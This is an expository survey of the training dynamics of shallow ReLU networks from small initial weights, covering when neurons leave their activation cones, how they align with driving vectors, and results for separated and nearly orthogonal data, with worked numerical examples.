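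Most neurons in this example eventually leave their starting wedge. Suppose the starting directions are uniform on the circle and the output weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. Among neurons with positive output weights, the quarter that start between 45° and 135° stay in their wedge, the quarter that are inactive on all the data never move, and the remaining half leave. Neurons with negative output weights move away from the vertical, so three quarters of them leave. As λ goes to zero, the share of all neurons that leave within the window approaches five eighths. Neurons with negative output weights leave most slowly when they start almost exactly along the driving vector. With λ = 0.000001 and ε = 1/4, only those that start within 1.5° of it are still in the upper wedge when the window ends.

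Other settings give similar results. In Town and colleagues' proof for perpendicular data, the neurons align with their driving vectors and switch off on some data points while their norms are still below √λ. *Support Vectors and Gradient Dynamics of Single-Neuron ReLU Networks* (2022) finds that a single neuron with a small starting norm tends to become active on all the data and then switch off on some of it, while one with a large norm tends to do the opposite. Every path that starts from a vanishingly small norm ends at the same local minimum, so the starting direction has no effect on the result in that network.

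A smaller initial norm can even make a neuron turn faster. In the model of *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), weights with a smaller norm do not move more slowly, and the neurons' directions align within a time roughly proportional to the initial norm.

Experiments on stochastic gradient descent also show directions moving first. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* reports that, in the run with 1,000 neurons described earlier, the largest angle to the eventual direction stayed below 0.05 radians at every monitored step from 4,340 until the network fitted the data. The loss changed little while the directions were first moving, so a flat loss curve doesn't show that neurons are keeping their directions.

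### Theorems that do confine a neuron

Boursier and Flammarion do prove that some neurons stay in their cones until τ, provided that the paper's assumptions on the data hold, λ is below the threshold and G has no saddle points. These are the neurons whose cone already contains aD, the vector along which their weights are moving, and those whose driving vector is zero.

The inner product w·x_k changes at the rate a(D·x_k). If the neuron starts inside such a cone and aD lies in the same cone, this rate has the same sign as w·x_k, so every inner product moves away from zero and the neuron cannot reach a boundary. The small norm keeps the network's output from pushing aD out of the cone, but whether aD is there initially depends on the data and on where the neuron starts. The neuron can also turn a long way inside the cone, as the one that starts at 50° does.

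Min and colleagues prove a different kind of confinement, in which a neuron can change cones but only in one direction. They assign each neuron to a class. Throughout the window, the neuron is active on at least as many points of its own class as at the start, and on at most as many points of the other classes. Once it is active on every point of its own class and no others, it stays that way for the rest of training.

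This guarantee requires much more than a small norm. As in the 2023 paper on classification, the inner product of two inputs must be positive if they belong to the same class and negative if they don't. Let μ_s be the smallest cosine between points of the same class and −μ_d the largest cosine between points of different classes. With inputs of equal length and three classes, μ_d·μ_s² must exceed 1/3. This is demanding because μ_d can be at most 1/2, since points from three classes cannot all have cosines below −1/2 with one another.

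Each neuron must also start well aligned with its class. Its total response to that class must be more than twice its total response to all the others, and with three classes its output weights must lie within about 41° of a target direction for the class. Random weights will often fail these conditions. Min and colleagues note that copying the starting directions from the data points and their labels meets the alignment requirement. They also believe that the angle condition is an artefact of their proof.

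### What the theorem leaves open

How Boursier and Flammarion's threshold depends on the number of data points n and the dimension d is mostly unknown. They say they cannot expect a precise answer for data as general as theirs, but they consider one feasible for typical data models, and they study the question for Gaussian inputs with linear labels in a follow-up paper. The threshold may shrink as n grows, because its formula takes a minimum over all activation patterns. More data creates more patterns, any of which may have a driving vector that lies just outside its cone.

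A single label can change the threshold a great deal. In the three-point example, lowering the middle label from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the driving vector of the wedge between 0° and 45° to within 0.3° of the boundary. At ε = 0.1, this reduces λ* from 0.0027 to 0.00016, but the neurons still go to the same vertical direction. An initial norm below the threshold is sufficient for alignment, but nothing in the proof indicates that alignment fails above it.

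Saddle points of G are a more serious difficulty. They do not occur with two-dimensional data or with the data sets in the earlier full analyses that Boursier and Flammarion list, but they can occur with more complex data. A neuron near a saddle can turn arbitrarily slowly, and Boursier and Flammarion see no way to bound the time it takes. Some neurons may therefore keep nearly the same direction throughout the window because of their position on the sphere rather than their norm.

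Boursier and Flammarion have a version of the theorem that allows saddles. The growth bound is the same, but the alignment result covers only neurons for which (w/a)·D is positive at the start. If all the labels are positive, this condition excludes every neuron with a negative output weight.

This version also requires the assumption that a neuron does not spontaneously leave a cone in which it could remain. Because the ReLU is not differentiable at zero, the gradient-flow equation can have several solutions from the same starting point. With one data point, x = 1 and y = 1, the equation allows a neuron whose input weight is exactly zero to stay there forever or to start growing at any later time.

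## Angles between starting weights and data points

A neuron can leave its activation cone no matter how small its norm is. Whether it leaves depends on the signs of the inner products between its driving vector and the data points, and these signs can be computed before training.

### The test for leaving a cone

Early in training, while the network's output is negligible, a neuron's inner product with a data point x_i changes at the rate a(D·x_i), where a is the neuron's output weight. If a is positive, the neuron can lose an active point only if D·x_i is negative and gain an inactive one only if D·x_i is positive. Neither can happen if D lies inside the cone of weights with the neuron's activation pattern, which makes D an extremal vector, so the neuron keeps that pattern for the whole early phase.

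If D lies outside the closed cone, the neuron has to leave, given enough time, because its direction tends towards D. (The one exception is a neuron pointing exactly away from D.) Until it leaves, its weight vector is w(0) + cD, where c grows from zero. It reaches the boundary of x_i when

c_i = −(w(0)·x_i) / (D·x_i),

and the first boundary it crosses is the one with the smallest positive c_i. Doubling w(0) doubles every c_i, so the initial scale changes neither the order of the crossings nor the direction of the neuron when it crosses. Write w₁ for the weight vector at the crossing, and p₁ and p(0) for the components of w₁ and w(0) along D. A balanced neuron crosses at time

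t = (1/‖D‖) · ln[(‖w₁‖ + p₁) / (‖w(0)‖ + p(0))],

which does not depend on the scale either. The scale matters only because the early phase lasts for a time proportional to ln(1/λ), which may or may not be long enough for the crossing.

The neuron at 27° in the three-point example gains a point in this way. Its starting weights are proportional to (2, 1) and its driving vector D is (0.333, 0.367). D·x₂ is 0.37 and D·x₃ is 0.7, so it cannot lose either of its active points. D·x₁ is also positive, at 0.033, and w(0)·x₁ is −1, so the neuron gains x₁, with c₁ = 30. It crosses at (2, 1) + 30D = (12, 12), which is at exactly 45°, at time 4.2, after growing 7.6-fold.

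A neuron with a negative output weight moves along −D, which reverses every sign in the test. It can lose only active points with D·x_i positive and gain only inactive points with D·x_i negative, and it stays in its cone if −D lies in that cone. This is why the definition of an extremal vector also allows driving vectors that lie in the mirror image of their cone.

When a neuron crosses a boundary, the driving vector D gains or loses the term e_i x_i/n, so the test has to start again in the new cone with the new D.

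### Two points with opposite labels

In a two-point example, x₊ = (1, 0) has label 1, x₋ = (−0.6, 0.8) has label −1, and the loss is the squared error averaged over the two points. The points are 127° apart. The lines perpendicular to them, where a neuron switches between active and inactive on each point, divide the plane of weights into four wedges.

| Angle of w | Active on | Driving vector at zero output |
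|---|---|---|
| −90° to 37° | x₊ | (0.5, 0) |
| 37° to 90° | x₊ and x₋ | (0.8, −0.4) |
| 90° to 217° | x₋ | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 217° to 270° | neither | 0 |

A neuron that starts along (1, 2), at 63°, is active on both points. If its output weight is positive, it becomes inactive on x₋, because D·x₋ is −0.8. Here c is 1.25, and the neuron reaches the crossing point (2, 1.5) at time 0.54. It is then active only on x₊. The new driving vector (0.5, 0) lies inside the neuron's wedge, and the neuron stays in that wedge while it turns towards 0°. If the output weight is negative, a neuron with the same start becomes inactive on x₊ instead. It crosses at (0, 2.5), also at time 0.54, and then turns towards x₋.

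Positive-weight neurons that start between 90° and 217° have a driving vector that points directly away from x₋. Those that start between 90° and the direction of x₋ gain x₊ before they lose x₋, and end up active on x₊ alone. Those that start between x₋ and 217° lose x₋ first, which leaves them inactive on all the data, and they never move again. For example, from (−1, 2), at 117°, the values of c are 3.3 for gaining x₊ and 4.4 for losing x₋, and the neuron gains x₊ at time 2.6 and loses x₋ at time 3.7. From (−1, 0), at 180°, the neuron loses x₋ at time 1.4. If the starting directions are uniform on the circle, about 60% of the positive-weight neurons end up active on x₊ alone and 40% end up inactive, including the 15% that start inactive.

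### Many points in two separated classes

The 2023 theorem of Min and colleagues extends this to any number of points and any dimension. It assumes that y_i y_j cos(x_i, x_j) is positive for every pair of points, and the separation μ is the smallest of these values. In the example above, μ is 0.6. The theorem also assumes a balanced network and the logistic or exponential loss, summed over the data.

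When the network's output is zero, each e_k is a positive multiple of the label y_k. Then y_i(D·x_i) is a sum of positive terms, one for each active point, so it is positive for every i. By the test, a neuron with a positive output weight can only gain positively labelled points and lose negatively labelled ones. The opposite holds for a neuron with a negative output weight. Each point therefore switches at most once, so a neuron's activation pattern can change at most n times.

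The time bound comes from adding up the durations of these patterns. Suppose the inputs have length 1 and the neuron is active on n_a of them. The squared length of the summed driving vector D contains n_a² terms, each at least μ, so D has length at least n_a√μ. Min and colleagues show that the neuron must then change its pattern within a time of order 1/(n_a√μ), unless it has already reached its final cone. On the slowest path, the neuron starts out active on every negative point and no positive one, then becomes inactive on the negative points one by one and active on the positive ones. The sum of 1/n_a along this path grows like ln n, so the total alignment time is of order (ln n)/√μ.

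Alignment has to finish before the output stops being negligible. With a summed loss, the guaranteed window is proportional to ln(1/(√m λ))/n, so the theorem requires λ to be at most of order

(1/√m) · exp(−(n/√μ) ln n).

Ignoring constants, λ√m must be about 10⁻²⁰ for 10 data points with μ = 0.25. For 100 points, it must be about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is too small for standard 64-bit arithmetic to represent.

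The theorem's three cones are S₊ (neurons active on exactly the positive points), S₋ (neurons active on exactly the negative points) and S_dead (neurons active on no points). By the end of the alignment time, each positive-weight neuron is in S₊ or S_dead, and each negative-weight neuron is in S₋ or S_dead. A positive-weight neuron that starts active on at least one positive point must reach S₊, because it cannot become inactive on that point. A neuron with a random starting direction has at least an even chance of starting active on a positive point, so if the network has k positive-weight neurons, the chance that none reaches S₊ is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

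Each neuron then stays in the cone it has reached for the rest of training, including while the network fits the data. This guarantee is stronger than Boursier and Flammarion's, which covers only the early phase, but it requires the separated classes. In a 2023 talk, Min and colleagues split the alignment phase into early alignment, while D still changes from cone to cone, and refined alignment, when D is fixed and the neuron closes in on the sum of its class's points. They give a time of order ln(1/δ)/(n√μ) for the cosine to come within δ of 1 in the refined stage. So the neurons that stay in their cones for the rest of training also lose their starting directions.

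### What happens as the separation shrinks

Min and colleagues trained 50 neurons on just two points, both labelled positive, with initial weights of standard deviation 10⁻⁶. When the cosine between the points was about 0.1, every positive-weight neuron that had not gone inactive ended up active on both. When they reduced the cosine to about 0.001, some neurons still pointed along one data point or the other at step 7,000, and one was still outside S₊ at step 21,000.

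The test accounts for the delay. A neuron active only on x₁ moves along x₁, and it gains x₂ only when its direction comes within about μ radians of x₁. If D has length 1 and the neuron starts 45° from x₁, on the side away from x₂, this takes 2.1 units of time for μ = 0.1 and 6.7 for μ = 0.001. The delay here grows like ln(1/μ), much more slowly than the theorem's 1/√μ. But if the early phase ends first, the neuron may never gain x₂.

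### The digits experiment

The theorem's assumption fails for raw images because pixel values are never negative, so no two images have a negative inner product. Subtracting the average image mostly fixes this. In the earlier run on the digits 0 and 1, most pairs of centred images had a positive inner product if they showed the same digit and a negative one if they showed different digits.

The starting weights in that run were tiny, but still far larger than the theorem's bound allows for a data set of this size. The theorem also requires balanced weights, and these were not balanced. The neurons aligned with their class sums anyway, so the theorem's conditions are evidently much stricter than necessary for this data set.

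The two class sums pointed in nearly opposite directions, so the positive-weight and negative-weight neurons lay close to a single line. Min and colleagues measured this with the stable rank, the sum of the weight matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest one. It fell below the theorem's limit of 2 and came close to 1. At step 15,000, the average positive-weight neuron and the average negative-weight neuron, drawn as images, each resembled the average centred image of its digit.

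Min and colleagues conjecture that the alignment later weakened because a few images violate the assumption, so some neurons also had to fit points from the other class, and the class sum is not the best direction for that. They repeated the experiment with the pairs 3 and 8, and 1 and 7.

### Points within 45° of a target neuron

The same one-way behaviour appears in regression when the angles between data points are small enough. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić) takes labels from a single target neuron, y = max(0, v·x), and assumes that every data point lies within 45° of v. Any two points are then less than 90° apart, and all the labels are positive. Every driving vector D is a positive combination of data points, so D·x_i is positive for all i as long as the neuron is active on at least one point. A positive-weight neuron therefore gains every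 point it lacks and loses none, while a negative-weight neuron loses every point it has.

To track the crossings, Chistikov and colleagues compare each neuron with a reference path that starts from the same weights without the factor λ and follows the equations with the network's output set to zero. They prove that the neuron crosses the same boundaries in the same order as the reference path, at times that differ by less than √λ. The zero-output test therefore gives the order of the crossings and, for tiny weights, their approximate times.

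After this phase, all the negative-weight neurons are inactive, and their norms are no larger than at the start. D now denotes the driving vector of a neuron active on all the data, and ε is at most 1/4. Until time ε ln(1/λ)/‖D‖, each positive-weight neuron that started active on at least one data point has a norm less than 2λ^(1−ε) times its unscaled starting norm. By then, the cosine of the angle between the neuron and D is at least 1 − λ^ε. The result again requires λ to be exponentially small in the number of data points, but only polynomially small in the width.

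Chistikov and colleagues trained 200 neurons by gradient descent on inputs of up to 1,024 dimensions, with initial weight scales λ from 16 down to about 10⁻⁸. The data points lay at around 45° from the target direction, so some of them violated the assumption that every point is within 45° of it. The largest angle between active neurons at the end of training still fell as λ fell.

### When the neuron's own output counts

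In all these cases the norm drops out because the output is negligible. *Support Vectors and Gradient Dynamics of Single-Neuron ReLU Networks* examines a single neuron f(x) = max(0, w·x), with no output weight, whose starting norm may be large. It assumes inputs with no negative entries, positive labels and a summed square loss. The test is the same, but the errors in D are now y_k − w·x_k, so D depends on the norm.

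If the neuron starts at αw₀, then D·x_j changes sign at

α_j* = (x_j · Σ y_k x_k) / (x_j · Σ (w₀·x_k) x_k),

where both sums run over the active points. Below this value the neuron's inner product with x_j rises, and above it the inner product falls.

Suppose x₁ = (1, 0) has label 1, x₂ = (0.6, 0.8) has any positive label, and the neuron starts at α(1, −1). It is active only on x₁, and D = (1 − α)(1, 0). The threshold for x₂ is α = 1, where the output at x₁ already equals its label. When α is below 1, the neuron moves horizontally towards the boundary of x₂, but it stops when its first coordinate reaches 1, so it reaches the boundary only if α is below 0.75. Starting below the threshold therefore means that the neuron first moves towards the boundary, but does not guarantee that it will cross.

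The paper also gives a condition under which a neuron keeps a point for good. Suppose some w* fits all the data exactly. Under gradient flow, half the squared distance ‖w − w*‖² changes at the rate −Σ(w·x_k − y_k)², summed over the active points, so the neuron never moves away from w*. The boundary of x_j lies at a distance y_j/‖x_j‖ from w*. A neuron that is active on x_j and starts closer to w* than this can never reach that boundary. Since y_j = x_j·w*, the condition is

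cos θ_j > ‖w(0) − w*‖ / ‖w*‖,

where θ_j is the angle between x_j and w*.

For a neuron with a tiny starting norm, the right-hand side is close to 1, so the condition protects almost no points at the start. Such a neuron first gains points according to the threshold above, and the condition starts to protect them as the neuron approaches w*. If the starting norm equals ‖w*‖ and the starting direction is at an angle β from w*, the right-hand side is 2 sin(β/2). The condition then protects points within 59° of w* when β = 30°, and none when β is 60° or more. The paper conjectures that the outcome is most sensitive to the starting direction when the starting norm is similar to ‖w*‖.

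A neuron that becomes inactive on a data point sometimes becomes active on it again. The paper proves that this never happens with two-dimensional inputs when the neuron's starting norm is tiny. In three dimensions, it gives an example with four points where the neuron loses a point, later regains it, and reaches the global minimum. In another example, with three points, the neuron loses one permanently and settles at a local minimum, although a single neuron active on all three could reach a lower loss. So a neuron's activation pattern during training does not reliably predict its final pattern unless something like the separation condition rules out reversals.

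### Neurons that start almost opposite to D

A neuron that has a positive output weight and points exactly away from D shrinks towards zero without turning. A neuron that starts close to that direction does turn, but only after a delay. In the example with x₊ and x₋, positive-weight neurons near x₋ are almost opposite to their driving vector. One that starts 1° from x₋, on the side that leads to inactivity, takes 9.5 units of time to become inactive on x₋, and by then its norm has fallen to 1.7% of its starting value. One that starts 0.1° away on the same side takes 14.1 units.

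The early phase may end before such a neuron has left its wedge. With ε = 1/4 and λ = 10⁻⁶, the guaranteed window lasts 3.9 units of time in this example, and positive-weight neurons starting in a 22° range around x₋ are still in their wedge when the window ends. At λ = 10⁻¹² the range shrinks to about 3°, and it vanishes only in the limit λ → 0.

Boursier and Flammarion's condition excludes these neurons. They note that every neuron satisfies it with probability 1 as the cutoff α₀ goes to zero, but that for any fixed α₀, a small fraction of the neurons in a very wide network will violate it.

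The delay is far longer when inputs come from a Gaussian distribution and the labels from a target neuron. Lee, Sim and Ye (2022), in *Magnitude and Angle Dynamics in Training Single ReLU Neurons*, derive the exact motion for a single balanced neuron learning a balanced target whose input weight has norm 1. If φ is the angle between the neuron and the direction opposite to the target's, then

dφ/dt = φ sin φ / (2π).

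The rate at which a neuron turns does not depend on its norm, even late in training when the output is no longer small. Near φ = 0, where the neuron points almost opposite to the target, the rate is proportional to φ². A neuron that starts at φ = 1° takes about 358 units of time to reach a right angle with the target, and one that starts at 10° takes about 34. Turning is slow there because few inputs activate both the neuron and the target, so the driving vector is small. Starts this close to opposite are rare in high dimensions, where a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to any given one.

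Starting opposite the final solution is different from starting opposite D. In *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) trained one neuron towards the target (1, 0) on Gaussian inputs with mean (0, 1), starting from (−1, 1), (−1, 0.5) and (−1, 0), the last of which is exactly opposite the target. The neuron eventually reached the target, but its angle to the target did not shrink steadily and could grow at first. They conclude that a proof based on a steadily shrinking angle cannot work for such data.

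### Neurons on a boundary

A random starting weight almost never lies exactly on a boundary, but a neuron can move onto one and stay there. When a neuron crosses the boundary of x_i and becomes active on x_i, D·x_i jumps by e_i‖x_i‖²/n, so its sign may differ on the two sides.

Let x₁ = (1, 0) have label 1, and let x₂ be the unit vector at 45° with label −1. A neuron with positive output weight that starts at −80° is active only on x₁ and turns towards 0°. At −45° it reaches the boundary of x₂. D·x₂ is 0.35 on the inactive side, which pushes the neuron across, and −0.15 on the active side, which pushes it back, so the neuron stays on the boundary and grows along it. Gradient descent with finite steps zigzags across the boundary. Chistikov and colleagues give this zigzagging as the reason one cannot always set the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 in the gradient-flow equation. Their assumption on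 the data rules this behaviour out, as does that of Min and colleagues, because in both settings D·x_i has the same sign on both sides of the boundary.

With the signs reversed, neurons that start close together on opposite sides of a boundary move apart. Let x₁ = (1, 0) and let x₂ be the unit vector at 120°, both with label 1. The boundary of x₂ is at 30°. A positive-weight neuron at 29° is active only on x₁ and turns to 0°, while one at 31° is active on both points and turns to 60°. This happens however small the initial scale is.

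### Neurons that never activate

A neuron that is inactive on every data point has no effect on the output at any of them, so it receives no gradient and never moves. This is the only case in which a neuron keeps its starting direction exactly throughout training. In their 2025 work on several classes, Min and colleagues call these directions trivial stationary points of the direction equation and list them separately from the extremal vectors. Leaky ReLUs don't have them, because inactive points still contribute to D.

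The number of neurons that start inactive on every data point depends on the angles between the points. If the inputs are independent and each is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, a neuron is inactive on all n of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ. This probability can be much higher for correlated data. In the setting of Chistikov and colleagues, if every point lies exactly 45° from the target and every pair is 60° apart, a random neuron is inactive on all n points with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 6% for 16 points. All the negative-weight neurons also go inactive during the early phase, so about 53% of the network in the 16-point example has stopped moving by the end of that phase. A wide network still has enough active neurons, because the chance that none of its m neurons has a positive weight and starts active on some point is at most (3/4)^m. That is about 6% for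 10 neurons and less than one in a million for 50.

A neuron that is active on some points can also fail to become active on the others. Yehudai and Shamir place one data point on each of the d coordinate axes, with signs chosen to suit the initialisation. The target neuron is active on all of them. The points are orthogonal, so D·x_i is zero for every inactive point, and the matching coordinate of w keeps its initial value throughout training. With probability approaching 1 exponentially fast in d, at least a quarter of the points start inactive, and the loss then stays at least 1/(8d) above its minimum. The result holds at any initial scale, provided the starting coordinates are independent.

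## Data points at nearly right angles

The data points in Yehudai and Shamir's example are orthogonal (at right angles to one another). This makes activation patterns much easier to predict, because a training step that fits one point does not change a neuron's inner product with the other points. The neurons' directions still change, often by large angles.

### Which points keep their status

Call w·x_i the neuron's response to x_i. A gradient step of size η on x_i alone adds (ηae_i/n)x_i to w, so the response to another point x_k changes by (ηae_i/n)(x_i·x_k), which is zero for orthogonal points. Under gradient flow on all the points together,

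d(w·x_i)/dt = a e_i ‖x_i‖²/n if x_i is active, and 0 if it is inactive.

This is the test for leaving a cone with all the cross terms removed. An inactive point therefore stays inactive for good, whatever the initial scale and however large the network's output becomes. What happens to an active point depends on whether its label has the same sign as the neuron's output weight a:

| | Label has the sign of a | Label has the opposite sign |
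|---|---|---|
| Starts active | Response grows until the network fits the point | Response falls to zero and stays there |
| Starts inactive | Response never changes | Response never changes |

The table applies when a keeps its sign and the output does not overshoot the labels. In that case, the starting weights determine the neuron's final active set, which contains the points where it starts active and the label has the same sign as a. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, 2025) prove that in high enough dimension, if |a| exceeds ‖w‖ at the start, the wrong-sign responses all reach zero within a time proportional to n.

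In one example, three orthogonal points x₁, x₂ and x₃ have length 1 and labels 1, 2 and −1. A balanced neuron with positive output weight starts along 3x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃, so it is active on x₁ and x₃, and its driving vector is (x₁ − x₃)/3. By time 1.4 it is inactive on x₃, and its angle to x₁ has fallen from 37° to 11°. It then keeps turning towards x₁. It never becomes active on x₂, although x₂ has the largest label and a positive neuron could help fit it.

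Some interaction remains even when the data points are nearly at right angles. Once one neuron fits a point, that point stops contributing to the other neurons' gradients. A neuron's responses to different points share a single output weight, so growth driven by one point raises the neuron's output on every point that activates it.

### Two directions that fit all the labels

*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* follows this process to the end of training for inputs of length 1 and balanced Gaussian starting weights. It assumes that at least one positive-weight neuron starts active on all positively labelled points, and at least one negative-weight neuron on all negatively labelled points. Let D₊ be the sum of y_k x_k/n over the positive points and D₋ the same sum over the negative points, and suppose D₊ is longer.

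In the first phase, all the neurons stay small, while the two groups named in the assumption turn towards D₊ and −D₋. In the second, the neurons along D₊ grow until they fit all the positive labels, which takes a time of about ln(1/λ)/‖D₊‖. If u is the sum of their squared norms, then

du/dt ≈ 2‖D₊‖ (1 − u/(n‖D₊‖)) u,

so u grows exponentially at first and levels off at n‖D₊‖, the square root of the sum of the squared positive labels. The loss then stays nearly flat until about ln(1/λ)/‖D₋‖, when the neurons along −D₋ become large enough to fit the negative labels. In the last phase, the remaining error shrinks exponentially to zero.

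In the three-point example with λ = 10⁻⁶, the network fits the positive labels at about t = 18.5 and the negative one at about t = 41. The neuron that started along 3x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ contributes almost nothing. If its starting norm is 10⁻⁶, its norm is still below 0.001 when the neurons along D₊ fit x₁, and then stops growing.

As λ goes to zero, the trained weights approach an exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This solution is equivalent to a network with two neurons, one along D₊ and one along −D₋. Every neuron that matters therefore changes direction during training, even though it keeps its right-sign points.

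The paper's experiment used 60 neurons and two orthogonal points, (2, 1) with label 1 and (−0.5, 1) with label −1. The loss dropped after about 5,000 steps and again after about 11,000. The ratio of these times is close to the ratio of ‖D₊‖ to ‖D₋‖, which is 2. A straight line passes through both points, but the trained function had two kinks because it has a smaller norm than the line.

The assumption about the starting directions is hard to satisfy. With 32 positive points, a random neuron has a positive output weight and starts active on all of them with probability 2⁻³³, or about one in 8.6 billion. The required initial scale also shrinks exponentially with n.

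### Narrower networks fit the data in stages

A network can fit orthogonal data with far fewer neurons. Each point needs at least one neuron that starts active there and has an output weight of the right sign. A random neuron meets both conditions with probability 1/4, so with m neurons and n points, the chance that some point has no such neuron is at most n(3/4)^m. A width of order ln n is therefore enough, and Dana and colleagues show that it is also necessary.

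When the balanced starting weights are very small, Town and colleagues' procedure predicts the whole course of training at these widths from the data and the starting weights, without training the network. A neuron's usable points are those it starts active on whose labels have the right sign. The neuron quickly aligns with the label-weighted sum of these points, and its norm then grows at the rate ‖D‖. The first neuron to reach a substantial size fits all its points almost at once and stops moving. Those points drop out of the other neurons' driving vectors, so the others turn to new directions and keep growing, but more slowly, until another neuron becomes large.

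Suppose there are four orthogonal points of length 1, all with label 1, and two neurons with positive output weights. Neuron A starts active on x₁, x₂ and x₃, and neuron B on x₃ and x₄. Their driving vectors have lengths 0.433 and 0.354, so A becomes large first, at about 2.31 ln(1/λ). Until then, B points midway between x₃ and x₄. Once A has fitted x₃, only x₄ still drives B, which turns 45° towards x₄ and becomes large at about 3.04 ln(1/λ). B's response to x₃ hardly changes during the turn, so B stays active on both x₃ and x₄.

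By the theorem, training converges to this sequence of jumps as λ goes to zero, with time measured in units of ln(1/λ). This requires every neuron to have at least one usable point and no two neurons to have the same set of usable points. Random starts satisfy these conditions with high probability if the width is at least of order ln n and not exponentially large.

The experiment used six neurons and 64 orthogonal points of length 1 in 64 dimensions, with positive labels and positive output weights. Each neuron's input norm and output weight started at e⁻⁵⁰⁰, about 10⁻²¹⁷, so Town and colleagues stored the logarithm of the scale separately to avoid numerical problems. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly at the times the procedure had predicted, first at about step 507,000. After that drop, the neurons that had not yet fitted any data turned quickly to their new predicted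 directions.

For each of the 64 points, there is a 1 in 64 chance that all six neurons start inactive, so only about 37% of random starts would have at least one active neuron on every point. In this run, training continued until the loss fell below 10⁻²⁰.

The final weights are larger than those of the minimum-norm solution, but only by a constant factor. In the four-point example, half the sum of the squared weights is √3 + 1, or about 2.73, compared with a minimum of 2. With many points, each new neuron fits about half of the remaining points of its sign. If all the labels have the same size and each neuron fits exactly half, the total is √(n/2) + √(n/4) + …, about 2.4 times the minimum. Town and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, √n, with high probability if the network is not too wide.

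They also trained networks of increasing width on 32 orthonormal points. As the width grew, the squared norm of the trained network approached the minimum when training started from tiny balanced weights, but kept increasing when it started from PyTorch's default weights.

### Why nearly orthogonal data are harder

At most d nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, and real data are rarely exactly orthogonal. Random points in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, but when the initial weights are small, even slight deviations from orthogonality matter.

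Suppose x₁ and x₂ have length 1 and x₁·x₂ = 0.01, and a neuron with a starting norm of 10⁻⁶ is active only on x₁. If its response to x₁ grows to 1, its response to x₂ rises by about 0.01, which is 10,000 times its starting norm. The neuron therefore becomes active on x₂ long before it is large. If x₁·x₂ were −0.01, a neuron that started active on both points could become inactive on x₂ in the same way, unless the gradient from x₂ prevented it. The smaller the starting weights, the smaller the inner product needed to change whether a neuron is active on a point.

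This is why *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* extends its analysis only to inner products of about the same size as λ. If they are much larger, the problem becomes as hard as it is for general data. The paper also reports an experiment with 200 neurons trained on 75 Gaussian points in 150 dimensions, starting from a scale of about 10⁻²². The early phases resembled the orthogonal case, as two clusters of neurons grew one after the other in nearly fixed directions. Later the neurons moved away from those two directions, which accounted for only about 80% of the variance of the final weights.

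### One active neuron per point

Dana and colleagues avoid this difficulty by not tracking each neuron's activation pattern. They prove that the network reaches zero loss as long as every point always has some active neuron. Their near-orthogonality assumption concerns the matrix of inner products between different points. Its largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, must be less than

(1/√n) · (shortest input length)² · (smallest |label|)/(largest |label|).

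For 100 random points of length 1 with labels of ±1, the limit is 0.1, which requires roughly 42,000 dimensions. In general, random data satisfy the assumption with high probability when d is at least a constant times n².

The theorem also assumes that |a| ≥ ‖w‖ for every neuron at the start, which keeps the signs of the output weights from changing during training. Under these assumptions, a width of 4 ln(n/p) is enough to reach zero loss with probability at least 1 − p. For 1,000 points and a 95% chance of success, this is 40 neurons. The theorem holds for any initial scale, so training in this setting does not need small initial weights to succeed.

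For each point x_i, the proof tracks the largest response among the neurons whose output weight has the same sign as y_i. When y_i is positive, there are two cases. If the network's output at x_i is zero or negative, the error there is at least y_i. Under the near-orthogonality assumption, x_i then pulls on these neurons more strongly than the other points combined, so the largest response rises. If the output is positive, at least one neuron with a positive output weight must be active on x_i, because only those neurons can make the output positive. In both cases, the largest response cannot fall to zero.

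The bound on the other points' pull depends on the initial loss. As written, this step requires the starting errors to be, on average, no larger than the largest label. Small initial weights guarantee this, but with large ones it must be assumed separately.

The result guarantees only that at least one neuron is active at each data point. The neuron that responds most strongly to a point can change during training, and the other neurons may become active or inactive at some points. The result therefore implies little about any particular neuron's cone or direction.

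Networks can also reach zero loss far outside the range of the theorem. Dana and colleagues trained 500 networks, each with about 39 neurons, on random data in 100 dimensions. The networks almost always reached zero loss with up to 2,900 points and almost never with more than 3,100. That many points in 100 dimensions are far from orthogonal, so reaching zero loss at these sizes is not evidence that activation patterns stay fixed.

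### Patterns that settle after one step

*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* tracks individual patterns, but for a more restricted initialization. It studies one neuron, or two neurons of opposite sign, with output weights fixed at 1 or −1. Each neuron must start active on every data point, with responses well below y_min, the smallest absolute label. For random inputs that vary equally in all directions, the dimension must be at least a large constant times n²(y_max/y_min)², where y_max is the largest absolute label. Inputs that vary more in some directions must meet a similar condition on their effective dimension.

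The paper analyses gradient descent with finite steps, and most of the change happens in the first step. For the summed loss, the step size is a constant fraction of 1/S, where S is the expected squared length of an input. With a step of 1/(2S), for example, a positive neuron's response to a point with label 1 rises from 0.01 to about 0.5, and its response to a point with label −1 falls to about −0.5. With 10 points in 2,000 dimensions, the other nine points typically alter each response by about 0.03.

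After this step, the positive neuron is active on exactly the positive points and the negative neuron on exactly the negative ones. With high probability, both patterns stay the same for the rest of training. Each neuron's responses to its inactive points are now comparable in size to the labels, so the small inner products between points are too weak to reverse their signs. These responses can still drift, but when w is written as a combination of the data points, the coefficient of each inactive point stays exactly constant, because gradient steps add only multiples of active points. While its pattern is fixed, each neuron behaves like linear regression on its active points, and its direction keeps changing until it fits them.

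When the data include both positive and negative labels, the final weights differ from the minimum-norm solution by a distance of order √(n/S). The paper describes the two as very close in high dimensions, but the solution's own norm is of the same order. With five labels of 1 and five of −1 in 2,000 dimensions, and a step size of 1/(2S), the positive neuron's minimum-norm weights have length about 0.05, and its trained weights differ from them by about 0.025. Raising the dimension shrinks both numbers but leaves their ratio at about one half.

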